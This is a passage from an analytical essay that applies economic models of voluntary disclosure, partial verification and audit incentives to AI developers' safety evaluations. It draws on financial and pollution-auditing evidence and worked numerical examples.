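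The public still learns more with the auditor, which publishes half of the 45% of the evidence that the developer withholds, so 78% comes out in total. If the developer had kept its old cut-off, 79% would have come out, so crowding out offsets less than two points of the auditor's contribution. In the approve-or-reject example, where the developer designed its own test, crowding out cancelled the auditor's whole contribution unless the auditor caught more than 57% of unsafe models.

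*The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020) proves a general version of this result for companies and financial analysts. More analyst coverage always leaves the market better informed, even when it makes companies disclose less. The companies that stop disclosing are near the cut-off, so their true value is already close to investors' estimate for a silent company. Analysts also expose very bad results that companies would never have volunteered.

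Some evidence supports both parts of this. When brokerages merged or closed, some companies lost analysts for reasons unrelated to the companies. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2014), whose work Frenkel and colleagues review, found that these companies were giving investors more earnings guidance a quarter later. Their shares had become harder to trade, and the extra guidance only partly offset this. But earnings guidance is routine, and investors ask for it. A developer may be much slower to volunteer an embarrassing safety result after an auditor leaves.

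What the auditor may publish also matters. If its contract lets it reveal only that the developer has a result, readers would assume that the result is in the worst half of the scale or lower. In the example, again with *q* = 0.5, they would put the model at about 0.15. A developer near the cut-off would rather publish than be rated that low, so voluntary disclosure rises to 70%. The public ends up almost as well informed as when the auditor publishes the results themselves. A developer that forbids its auditor to publish figures but allows a list of the tests the auditor has seen may therefore reveal more than it intended.

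### A cost for getting caught

Suppose now that a developer caught withholding loses an extra amount *c*, on top of whatever the bad result itself does to readers' estimate. A developer that publishes gets *x*. One that stays silent gets *N* if the auditor misses the result and *x* − *c* if the auditor publishes it, for an average of (1 − *q*)*N* + *q*(*x* − *c*). Publishing is therefore the better choice when

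*x* > *N* − *qc* / (1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, the cut-off falls to 0.258 and the developer publishes about 74% of its results. At *c* = 0.5, the cut-off reaches zero, so the developer publishes everything and the auditor never finds anything.

The condition for full disclosure comes from the developer with the most to hide. If every developer with evidence publishes, silence shows that there was no evidence, so *N* = 0.5. A developer with *x* = 0 gets nothing by publishing and (1 − *q*) × 0.5 − *qc* by staying silent. It publishes if the second amount is no greater than zero, which requires

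*c* ≥ (1 − *q*) / (2*q*).

If an auditor has a 10% chance of exposing a withheld result, *c* must be 4.5. The developer loses at most 0.5 from the bad result itself, so this is the same ten-to-one ratio as in the earlier arithmetic on fear of exposure.

| Chance that the auditor finds and publishes a withheld result (*q*) | Results the developer publishes if *c* = 0 | Results the public learns if *c* = 0 | Results the developer publishes if *c* = 0.2 | *c* needed for full disclosure |
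|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 62% | 60% | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 57% | 68% | 63% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 78% | 74% | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 53% | 88% | 100% | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 51% | 95% | 100% | 0.06 |

Without a cost *c*, a better auditor always makes the developer publish less. A small cost is enough to reverse this. If *c* is above about 0.06, an auditor of any quality makes the developer publish more than it would with no auditor. But the increase is small until the auditor is fairly good, and a weak auditor combined with a modest cost hardly changes how much the developer publishes.

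### What *q* and *c* stand for

In this example, *q* covers both finding a result and getting it published, so it depends on the auditor's access and publication rights. If an auditor would find 80% of withheld results but its contract lets the developer block nine out of ten findings, *q* is only 0.08 and full disclosure needs a *c* of 5.75. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, cites Charnock and colleagues' argument that restricted access makes auditors miss more real problems.

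The cost *c* could be a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of trust among customers and regulators. It could also be political. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, show that companies may disclose more to prevent stricter rules, but mostly only as much as they need to. They suggest that self-regulation may fail partly because companies free-ride, each preferring that the others disclose.

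Unlike *c*, some penalties can reduce disclosure. In Dye's model, a seller caught withholding bad news has to compensate the buyer in proportion to the overpayment. Over a wide range of cases, raising the compensation makes the seller disclose less. A seller right at the cut-off hasn't overcharged, so the threat of damages doesn't affect his choice. But buyers will now pay more when a seller is silent, because they may get some of the money back, and that makes silence more attractive. If the numbers in the example described a sale, with half of withholders caught afterwards and made to pay damages equal to the overpayment, disclosure would fall from 59% to 55%. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye 2017), the published version, finds that a higher chance of getting caught also reduces disclosure.

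To have the same effect as *c*, a penalty must hurt a developer even when the omission was minor, and it must not reassure the people judging the developer's silence. A fixed fine for each omitted test comes closer to meeting these conditions than compensation for customers does.

Legal duties to disclose bad news can also lead companies to disclose less good news. In Franke and Simons's model, companies with a value below a legal threshold must disclose it, and those further below the threshold are more likely to be caught if they don't. The worst companies comply, the middling ones stay silent (some legally and some not), and the best disclose voluntarily. Stronger enforcement makes more of the bad companies comply, which raises investors' opinion of those that stay silent, so some good companies stop disclosing. Fewer companies disclose overall, but investors misprice them less. Marinovic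 and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, likewise find that the risk of lawsuits over hidden bad news reduces disclosure of good news, though they still think a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information out.

Franke and Simons also find that, of the two ways of being stricter, better detection increases compliance more than higher penalties do. Under their formula, if the detection rate is at most 60% and the penalty equals the overvaluation, only the worst 17% of the companies under the duty comply. Raising the penalty by half brings that to 33%, while raising detection by half brings it to 44%. Detection has the larger effect because it also makes a company more likely to lose the gain from hiding, whereas a higher penalty only increases what the company pays once it is caught.

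### Auditors who find what the developer did not know

The auditor in the example finds only results that the developer already has, as if it were reading the developer's files. An auditor who runs its own tests may discover a danger that the developer never looked for. If such an auditor finds nothing and the developer is silent, readers have less reason to think that the developer has no results, and more reason to think that it is hiding them.

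Frenkel and colleagues show that as coverage increases, companies disclose less if analysts become more likely to discover what the company already knows, and more if analysts become more likely to discover what it doesn't know. In the example without a penalty, an auditor who finds the truth half the time, whether or not the developer knows it, leaves disclosure at 59%. An auditor who finds it half the time when the developer has no evidence, and never otherwise, raises disclosure to 63%. Frenkel and colleagues interpret the brokerage studies as a sign that analysts mostly discover what managers already know.

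The same independence makes a penalty harder to apply. When an auditor publishes a danger that the developer hadn't mentioned, the developer can say that it didn't know. Frenkel and colleagues let the penalty depend on how likely investors think it is that the company knew, and find that no penalty, however high, produces full disclosure. As companies disclose more, a company is less likely to have known about a problem it didn't disclose, so investors blame it less. This result depends on the auditor sometimes finding things the company doesn't know. In the example, the auditor finds the truth half the time, whether or not the developer knows it. A penalty of 0.5, scaled by the chance that the developer knew, gets disclosure to 70% instead of 100%. Multiplying that penalty by nine only gets it to 91%.

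An auditor with internal test reports can show that the developer knew about a danger, which an auditor with only API access usually can't do, however good its tests are. Access to records therefore raises the penalty for withholding results as well as the chance of exposure, which is a reason to value it even when the auditor could have found the same danger by testing.

Unreliable outside information can also make companies disclose less. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) adds a public report that may be true or made up, and investors can't tell which. If the report is very favourable and the company hasn't confirmed it, investors conclude that it is false, because a company with such good news would have published it. They then think the company is more likely to have no information at all, so they hold its silence against it less. In the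 main version of the model, such reports always reduce the company's disclosure. Rumours about an unreleased AI model might have a similar effect, though investors could still learn more in total, since the reports are sometimes true.

A regulator might even want a company to stay quiet. *Inside and Outside Information* (Quigley and Walther, 2024) models a regulator who designs a public test of a company that can also disclose verifiable information at a cost. The regulator does best with "public speech and private silence", which means choosing a test that gives insiders an incentive to say nothing. The paper applies this result to bank stress tests. The result fits a regulator who can design the test it wants, but a safety auditor with a week of access is much less able to replace what the developer would have said.

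### Developers who stop looking

A developer can avoid having to disclose a test result by not running the test. Dahm and colleagues model this choice using a drug company that decides how much to invest in a trial and an agency that may detect concealed results and fine the company. They find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes the company less willing to run trials.

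In the example, suppose the developer decides privately whether to run the test, and readers still think there is a 50% chance it has evidence. With no auditor, having a result raises the developer's expected payoff by 0.17, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. With *q* = 0.5 and no penalty, the gain is 0.10. With a penalty of *c* = 0.2, it is 0.06, and at *c* = 0.5, where the developer would publish everything, it is zero. In that last case, a developer that cared only about readers' estimate would not run any test that cost it money.

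The gain disappears completely because the example rewards each improvement in readers' estimate equally. Dahm and colleagues show that testing can survive strict enforcement if the rewards for an excellent result are large enough, as they may be for a drug that proves much better than its rivals. They also give a case in which tolerating some concealment is better than eliminating it, because a single policy covers several markets and strict enforcement would stop testing in one of them. AI developers have other reasons to test, such as finding faults before customers do, so strict enforcement is most likely to discourage tests whose only use is to show outsiders how risky a model is.

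### When a developer wants to sound alarming

All these models assume that a developer wants its AI to look safe. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), instead considers a developer that wants to convince a rival of a danger. Two competing labs each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

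A lab might share only its most frightening results to make its warning sound more severe. Its rival knows this, and also has reason to suspect that the lab is trying to slow it down. Selective disclosure can therefore undermine trust in real evidence. The paper also finds that labs may set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so that even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action.

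According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. That is hard between competitors, since the evidence may reveal how a lab trains its models. An auditor that both labs trust could check the evidence for the rival, but it would have to see the reassuring results as well as the alarming ones. If it confirmed only the results the lab had selected, the rival's main suspicion, that the lab was withholding reassuring results, would remain.

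## Models and experiments with an auditor that can check only one part

The withholding example used one number, *q*, for the auditor's chance of exposing any hidden result. Real access is uneven. An auditor may be able to test a model's hacking skills thoroughly but have no way to check what went into its training data, and the developer usually knows this before it writes its claims. How honest those claims are then depends on who decides what the auditor checks and whether the developer can predict that choice.

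Economists study partial checking with models in which a sender makes a claim with several parts and a receiver can check only one of them. The sender can say anything, true or false, without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. These models are mostly about misreporting, whereas the disclosure models were about withholding, because companies in them could stay silent but not lie.

### Letting the developer set the odds

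*Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) begins with a firm hiring a programmer. The candidate has a math score and a coding score, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He knows both scores and wants the firm to think their total is as high as possible. The firm has time for only one test, which reveals the exact score for one skill.

If the firm decides in advance to test math, it learns nothing about coding. It does better by letting the candidate choose, because he will choose his stronger skill. If he takes the math test and scores 0.8, the firm knows his coding score is between 0 and 0.8, so it estimates his total at 1.2.

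The firm can even learn both scores exactly. It asks the candidate what share of his total skill is math, then uses his answer as the probability of giving him the math test. A candidate with 0.6 in math and 0.2 in coding should answer 75%. That answer tells the firm that his math score is three times his coding score, so it can test either one and calculate the other.

Suppose this candidate lies and says that his skills are equal. Half the time the firm tests math, sees 0.6, credits him with 0.6 in both skills and puts his total at 1.2. The other half it tests coding, sees 0.2 and puts his total at 0.4. The average is 0.8, which is his true total, so he gains nothing by lying. The same holds for any share *p* he might report, when his true scores are *x* and *y*:

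*p* × (*x* / *p*) + (1 − *p*) × (*y* / (1 − *p*)) = *x* + *y*.

Exaggerating the weaker skill raises the firm's estimate if the firm tests the stronger one, but it also makes the firm more likely to test the weaker one, and the two effects cancel exactly.

For an AI developer, the two scores could be a model's safety against misuse in hacking and in biology. The developer would tell the auditor each area's share of the total score, and the auditor would choose which area to test at random, using those shares as the odds. The auditor wouldn't need to know beforehand which scores were likely. It also wouldn't need to commit to following the random choice, because once it believes the developer's report, it expects to reach the same conclusion from either test.

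For the method to work, the developer must know both scores, and the test must measure one of them precisely. A week of testing with standard tools is far less precise than that. But small errors don't necessarily ruin the method. Carroll and Egorov's working paper includes an example in which the receiver learns almost everything from a slightly noisy test.

### When one check is not enough

The method also depends on how the developer's reward combines the parts of its claim. Carroll and Egorov show that one check is enough to reveal everything if the reward is submodular, meaning that strength in one area adds less when the developer is already strong in another. If the reward is strictly supermodular, meaning that strength in one area adds more when the other is also strong, no way of choosing a single check reveals everything.

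The following numbers are the author's own. A model is either safe or unsafe in each of two areas, hacking and biology. A developer caught lying gets nothing.

| How the areas combine | Reward if safe in one area | Reward if safe in both | Highest chance of testing the safe area that still deters a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Supermodular | 3 | 10 | 30% |

A developer whose model is safe only in hacking might claim that it is safe in both areas. The developer gets 10 if the auditor tests hacking, because the model passes, and nothing if the auditor tests biology. In the submodular case an honest developer gets 6, so lying is no better than honesty as long as the chance of a hacking test is at most 60%. For the same reason, the chance of a biology test must be at most 60% to deter a developer whose model is safe only in biology. The auditor can meet both conditions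 by tossing a coin to choose which area to test.

In the supermodular case, the auditor's chance of checking each area would have to be at most 30%, but the two chances must add up to 100%. If the auditor tosses a coin, the developer earns 5 on average by lying and 3 by being honest. In general, with two areas, full learning is possible only if the reward for being safe in both is no greater than the sum of the two separate rewards. A reward of 10 meets this condition when the separate rewards are 6 each, but not when they are 3 each, as in the supermodular case.

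Safety decisions often look supermodular, meaning that safety in one area counts for more when the other areas are also safe. A model that resists hackers but helps people make biological weapons is unacceptable. If the regulator judges a model by its weakest area, the developer of a model that is unsafe in one area gets no reward by being honest, so it has nothing to lose by lying. Carroll and Egorov use a reward equal to the lower of two scores as an example where full learning is impossible. If the reward depends on the higher score, the auditor only has to test the area that the developer rates higher.

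Carroll and Egorov assume that the receiver can't change the sender's rewards, which fits an auditor who reports findings but doesn't decide what happens next. A regulator with the power to fine could remove the incentive to lie in the supermodular example. With a coin toss and a fine of 4 for a false claim, the lie would earn 5 − 2 = 3 on average, no more than honesty. A risk-averse developer is also easier to keep honest, because telling the truth brings a certain reward and lying is a gamble. Carroll and Egorov prove that any rule that works for a risk-neutral sender also works for a risk-averse one.

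### Steering the auditor to the strongest part

In *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025), a receiver says yes or no to a sender who always wants a yes, and neither can commit to anything in advance. If the receiver couldn't check any part of the sender's claim, the sender's words would have no effect, because every sender would say whatever made a yes most likely. When the receiver can check one part, the sender's words matter because they can influence which part the receiver checks.

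Ball and Gao focus on equilibria in which the sender names her best areas without ranking them. The receiver checks one of these at random and says yes if it is good. Their numerical example has four areas, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. For AI, the areas could be four kinds of risk, and a regulator helped by an auditor could approve a model if it expects the number of safe areas to reach some minimum.

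If the developer says nothing and the auditor checks an area at random, half of all models pass. The regulator expects three safe areas after a pass and one after a fail, so it approves only the models that pass if its threshold for approval is between one and three. If the developer names its safest area and the auditor checks that one, every model with at least one safe area passes. The figures below follow from Ball and Gao's formulas.

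| Areas the developer names | Models approved per 100 | Highest bar at which the auditor follows the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 1.67 |
| Two | 70 | 2.00 |
| Three | 60 | 2.33 |
| None (random check) | 50 | – |

With a higher bar, the regulator would rather have the auditor ignore the developer's advice and check an area that the developer didn't name. The developer can prevent this by naming more areas, which makes the check harder to pass. Ball and Gao prove that the sender (here, the developer) can gain from communicating only when the bar is in a middle range, which is 1 to 2.33 in this example. Below that range the receiver (the regulator) approves anyway, and above it no message helps.

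The regulator gains much less. Following the advice is worth exactly as much to it as a random check when the bar is at the highest level in a row of the table, and slightly more at lower bars. Suppose the bar is 1.5, each approved model counts as its number of safe areas minus 1.5, and each rejected model counts as zero. The regulator's average is 0.80 if the developer names one area and 0.75 with a random check. Of the 80 models it approves on the developer's advice, 20 have only one safe area, compared with 5 of the 50 it would approve after a random check. The advice is still slightly better for the regulator because it also approves more of the models with two or three safe areas.

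Ball and Gao also establish a limit that holds in every equilibrium. In the example, a model with three safe areas must be approved at least three-quarters as often as a model with four, because its developer can make the same claims as the developer of the fully safe model, and a single check misses the one unsafe area three times out of four on average. The same reasoning applies to models with fewer safe areas, so a regulator that always approves fully safe models must also approve at least a quarter of those with only one safe area. Extra checks help, but similar equilibria exist whenever the regulator can check several areas and not all of them.

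### What people did in the laboratory

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested how people behave when the person hearing a claim can check only half of it. They recruited 192 students at the University of Nottingham and assigned each to be a sender or a receiver for 30 rounds, randomly re-paired each round. The sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver then saw one of the cards and either accepted or rejected the hand.

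A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11, which happens 44% of the time. Senders earned a point, worth 50 pence, whenever the receiver accepted. Receivers earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. The receiver chose which card to see in half the sessions, and the sender chose in the other half. Burdea and colleagues used the same 1,440 random hands in both versions.

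| | Receiver chose the card | Sender chose the card |
|---|---|---|
| Good hands described truthfully | 92% | 85% |
| Bad hands described truthfully | 19% | 20% |
| Receiver saw the stronger card (by the sender's claim or in fact) | 65% | 96% |
| Receiver's decision was correct | 78% | 77% |
| Sender's hand was accepted | 54% | 53% |

The third row covers only hands that the sender claimed were good, and leaves out ties. The small differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant.

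The experiment builds on two models by Glazer and Rubinstein, from 2004 and 2006. In theory, the receiver can do equally well in both versions by accepting a hand only if it contains a 7 or higher. That rule gives the right answer for 66 of the 81 possible hands, or 81%. Both groups of receivers scored lower than this, but much higher than the 56% they could have scored by rejecting every hand.

Senders with a bad hand and one strong card mostly behaved as the theory suggests. They told the truth about the strong card and exaggerated the weak one 79% of the time when they chose which card would be checked, and 61% when the receiver chose. Receivers were less predictable. When they had the choice, they checked the card that the sender claimed was higher only about two-thirds of the time, and none did so every time. Their checks exposed a lie in 30% of the hands that senders claimed were good,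 compared with less than 4% when senders chose the card. Receivers rejected nearly all the hands in which a lie was exposed.

Average results were similar whether the sender or the receiver chose the card, because each version helped different senders. Senders with a bad hand and a card of at least 7 won acceptance 68% of the time when they chose the card and 44% when the receiver chose. Senders with a bad hand and no such card did better when the receiver chose (23%, compared with 14%), probably because receivers were more willing to trust a middling card that matched the claim.

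Receivers could have made better use of choosing which card to check. Burdea and colleagues calculate that receivers who responded optimally to how senders behaved would have been correct 85% of the time when they chose the card and 83% when the sender chose. They could have come within a percentage point of the 85% with a simple rule of always checking the higher claim and accepting only if that claim was true, the card was at least 7 and the sender had claimed a good hand.

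The published version of *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2023) adds a third treatment, in which the receiver can't check anything, and finds that evidence helps the receiver. Burdea and colleagues didn't fine anyone for lying, and random pairing gave senders little chance to build a reputation. A company that could be fined and had a reputation to protect would probably lie less than the students did.

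### Auditors that announce their limits

A developer can't predict random checks, but many audits follow a published plan that shows where the auditor will look hardest. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an audit that publishes statistics about several kinds of harm, with random noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor decides how much noise to add to each statistic and where to investigate further. The developer sees this plan and then decides how to divide its effort among the harms. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds.

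The developer puts more effort into reducing harms that the auditor observes well and less into those it observes poorly. If the harms are otherwise alike, more harm remains where the auditor sees least. Burnat and Davidson call these areas strategic blind spots. In one of their examples, three equal harms each fall to 84% of their original level when the auditor gives them equal attention. When the auditor concentrates on one, that harm falls to 69%, but the other two fall only to 95%.

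Total harm is slightly higher with the concentrated audit, but a regulator that considers the first harm three times as important would still prefer it. Burnat and Davidson prove that blind spots make matters worse in a symmetrical case with two harms, but because of cases like this one, they don't claim that this always holds. They haven't tested whether real developers respond this way.

The developer in this model never lies or hides anything. If it reported accurately on the harms the auditor examined closely, its disclosures would show improvement even though the other harms were worse than they would have been if the auditor had examined all harms equally closely. Readers who assumed the closely examined harms were representative of the whole AI system would be misled.

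An auditor can also reveal too much about the standard she will apply. Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, studies an auditor who can't dictate what a company reports but can refuse to accept it. Suppose the auditor has privately decided on the right value for an asset. The company's manager knows only that this value is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 9, and he wants to report the highest figure she will accept. Her loss is the square of the error if she accepts a report and 1 if she rejects it, so she accepts any report within 1 of the right value.

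If the auditor says nothing, the manager does best by reporting 8. The auditor accepts this only when the right value is at least 7, and her average loss is 5/6. If she tells him the right value, he knows the most she will accept and reports exactly 1 too much every time, so her loss is always 1. An auditor who can only state the exact value or stay silent therefore does best here by staying silent.

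A vague answer works better. If the auditor tells the manager only whether the value is between 1 and 2, between 2 and 5, or between 5 and 9, the manager reports 2, 4 or 8, and the recipient's average loss falls to 7/12. Matsuno shows that ranges of equal width are best in this example. By the model's formulas, five equal ranges would reduce the recipient's loss to about 0.25, and she would never reject a report, because the manager would learn enough to avoid rejection but not enough to report the highest figure she would accept.

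Auditors approve the financial statements of more than 99% of public companies in the US, and Matsuno suggests that this may be partly because of the guidance they give beforehand. An auditor who never rejects a statement may therefore have led companies to change a great deal, or may simply accept whatever they write. The approval rate alone can't distinguish between the two.

Most auditors of AI models have no veto, and their closest substitute is to withhold an endorsement or publish a disagreement. Matsuno's manager also knows nothing that the auditor doesn't, whereas an AI developer usually knows much more. The problem could still arise if an auditor told a developer exactly how strong a claim about a safeguard it would endorse, because the developer could then make the strongest claim within that limit.

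### When the developer chooses what may be checked

Carroll and Egorov's method lets the developer influence the odds that each area is checked. It stops working if the developer also controls the random draw, because the developer can then pick its stronger area every time. Letting the developer pick may still be better for readers than auditing an area fixed in advance. In the programmer example, the firm's average squared error in estimating the candidate's total skill is 0.083 if the firm fixes which skill to test and 0.042 if the candidate chooses.

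This result reverses if readers care about the weakest area. By the same calculation, their average squared error in estimating the lower score is 0.033 if the auditor fixes the area and 0.042 if the developer chooses it. The developer always shows its higher score, so readers learn only that the other score is below it. An auditor who fixes the area will sometimes see the lower score itself.

The regulator in Ball and Gao's example instead loses the option of checking a different area. With a bar of 2 safe areas, a developer that can only give advice has to name two areas, and gets 70 of every 100 models approved. If the developer can choose which area to show, it shows a safe one whenever it has one. The regulator then expects 2.5 safe areas and approves, which raises approvals to 80 in 100 and lowers the regulator's average gain from 0.5 to 0.4.

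Burdea and colleagues conclude that receivers aren't hurt by letting the sender choose which card is checked, and their data support this for the game they ran. But the receivers made poor use of the choice when they had it. Only the total of the cards mattered, so a strong card could make up for a weak one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an audit where one dangerous area should be enough to stop a release.

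A developer can do more damage by ruling an area out completely than by choosing among the areas that remain. Burnat and Davidson state that their results don't hold if the developer can replace or degrade the channel through which the auditor observes harm. An auditor in Matsuno's position loses its advantage if its contract already lists every test and pass mark. These points matter in practice when auditors and AI companies agree on the scope of an audit.

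The submodular example shows how much excluding an area from testing weakens deterrence. If the auditor tests biology 40% of the time, a developer whose model is safe only in hacking gains nothing by claiming that it is safe in both areas. If the chance of a biology test falls to 10%, deterring the lie takes a fine of 30, three times the reward for a fully safe model. If the developer can rule out biology tests, no fine will deter the lie, because the auditor can never catch it.

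## Field evidence from pollution and financial auditing

The formal models predict anything from full disclosure to none, depending on what the auditor can see and publish and on how much the developer loses by hiding a result. Field studies can test these predictions only where auditing conditions changed for some companies but not for similar ones. Pollution control and financial auditing offer a few such cases, with the polluting factory or listed company in the position of the AI developer. In the main studies, every company was already supposed to have an auditor, and the studies examined changes in the auditor's terms of work or in whether anyone could check the auditor.

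### A trial with pollution auditors

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the factory and to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

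Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, and about half of them, chosen at random, came under new terms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
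- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers backchecked a sample of those plants too, without warning their auditors, to compare reported pollution with measured pollution under both systems. The first row below is calculated from their regression estimates.

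| | Old terms, auditor's report | Old terms, backcheck | New terms, auditor's report | New terms, backcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, all pollutants | 15.5% | 44.3% | 33.1% | 38.5% |
| Readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old terms, auditors reported about a third as many violations as the backchecks found. Many of their false readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

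The improvement came from the same firms reporting differently, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. Duflo and colleagues found that a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new terms than at one under the old terms.

Plants under the new terms also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. How the regulator penalised plants probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases where readings were up to 1.5 times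 the limit, compared with over 70% where they were more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour mainly where they were likely to bring a severe penalty.

This effect is less certain in size than the effect on auditors, because the estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine, such as the plants' records of earlier violations.

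### How much of the improvement came from being watched

Auditors under the new terms began reporting more pollution in the first season, a year before their pay depended on accuracy. The researchers had announced no penalty for inaccurate reports, and at the end of the first year the regulator received only summary figures, which it could not use to punish particular plants. This looks like a presence effect, since reports improved before anyone had been penalized for a false one.

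But the trial introduced backchecks, random assignment and fixed pay together, so it cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needed the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the backchecks. Random assignment would do little if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. If nobody checked their work, auditors could keep a higher fee without taking the measurements.

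The trial offers some weaker evidence on individual parts of the new terms. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution under the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old terms. All the auditors under the new terms became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump, but the timing fits the bonuses well.

A smaller result bears more directly on presence. The researchers did not backcheck plants under the old terms until late in the trial, so auditors had no reason to expect checks there before then. Once these backchecks began, audit firms that had recently had a client backchecked reported more accurately at plants under the old terms. Their reports did not change at plants under the new terms, where backchecks had been routine for nearly two years. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the auditors had realised they could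 be checked anywhere, though they call this evidence tentative.

The new terms had no clear effect on whether plants withheld audits. In each year, about 30% of the plants under the new terms submitted no audit, compared with 26% in the first year and 36% in the second under the old terms. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of these plants had closed or claimed to be exempt, but others chose to risk a penalty, which by law could include closure. When Duflo and colleagues looked only at plants that submitted audits, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. They take this as a sign that especially dirty plants under the old terms were avoiding the audit system. If AI auditing worked the same way, better terms for auditors would make published results more reliable but would not lead developers to publish results they had decided to withhold.

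### Auditors that US inspectors can and cannot reach

Financial auditing is a closer match to a pure presence effect. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The PCAOB must inspect most audit firms at least once every three years, and every year if they have 100 or more of these companies as clients. It must also publish a report on each inspection, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains.

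Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, on grounds of sovereignty. Companies from those countries could still list their shares in the US. This created two groups of foreign companies in the same market, those whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect and those whose auditors it could not.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors open to PCAOB inspection with auditors who were not. Those open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive. Their clients' filings reported more material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in financial controls, and showed less earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before PCAOB inspections existed. The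 later difference appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

An auditor who fears criticism may also raise doubts about healthy companies, so more warnings are not necessarily more accurate. *Blind Spots*, a 2013 conference paper with the same design and similar results, uses the neutral term "reporting conservatism". The fall in earnings management suggests a real improvement, but researchers estimate earnings management from patterns in the accounts rather than observing it directly.

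Of the three measures, only earnings management mainly reflects what the company itself reports. The going-concern opinion is the auditor's own statement, and the auditor has a large part in deciding whether a weakness counts as material. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a system card in which the auditor's section became franker and the developer's own account of its tests changed less.

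*Blind Spots* describes access as "akin to the threat of inspection", which would mean that auditors improved because the PCAOB could inspect their files, whether or not it had. But countries that allow inspections have both auditors the PCAOB has already inspected and auditors it hasn't yet, so some of the improvement may have come from inspectors telling auditors what they had done wrong.

Actual inspections also appear to matter. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the US but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. They found that an auditor's first inspection improved its audits beyond the effect of the threat of inspection. The difference between countries that allow inspection and those that refuse it is therefore best read as a combination of the effects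 of the threat and of inspection itself. It is an upper limit on the presence effect only if nothing else changed.

Governments decided whether to admit the inspectors, so other things could also have changed. The two groups were similar beforehand, which makes it less likely that their auditors had always differed but does not rule out the effect of later events, such as tougher local enforcement in the countries that cooperated.

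A comparison within the inspection system avoids some of these problems. In *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, Tanyi and Litt (2016) compared clients of audit firms that are inspected every year because they have many public clients with clients of smaller firms, which are inspected less often. Before inspections began, the two groups of clients were about equally likely to misstate their accounts. From 2004 to 2011, clients of annually inspected firms were significantly less likely to do so. Both kinds of firm knew that the PCAOB would inspect them, so the possibility of inspection alone can't explain the gap. The frequency of inspection probably mattered, although the annually inspected firms were also larger and may have responded differently to other reforms of the period.

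### What companies gain and what auditors fear

A company may also benefit when someone else has checked its auditor. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) found that after inspectors identified no deficiencies in their auditor's work, companies raised extra outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. According to an earlier draft, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, these companies were outside the US and not themselves subject to US regulation, but their auditors were inspected because they had US-registered clients. Shroff matched the companies with similar ones whose auditors had no such clients.

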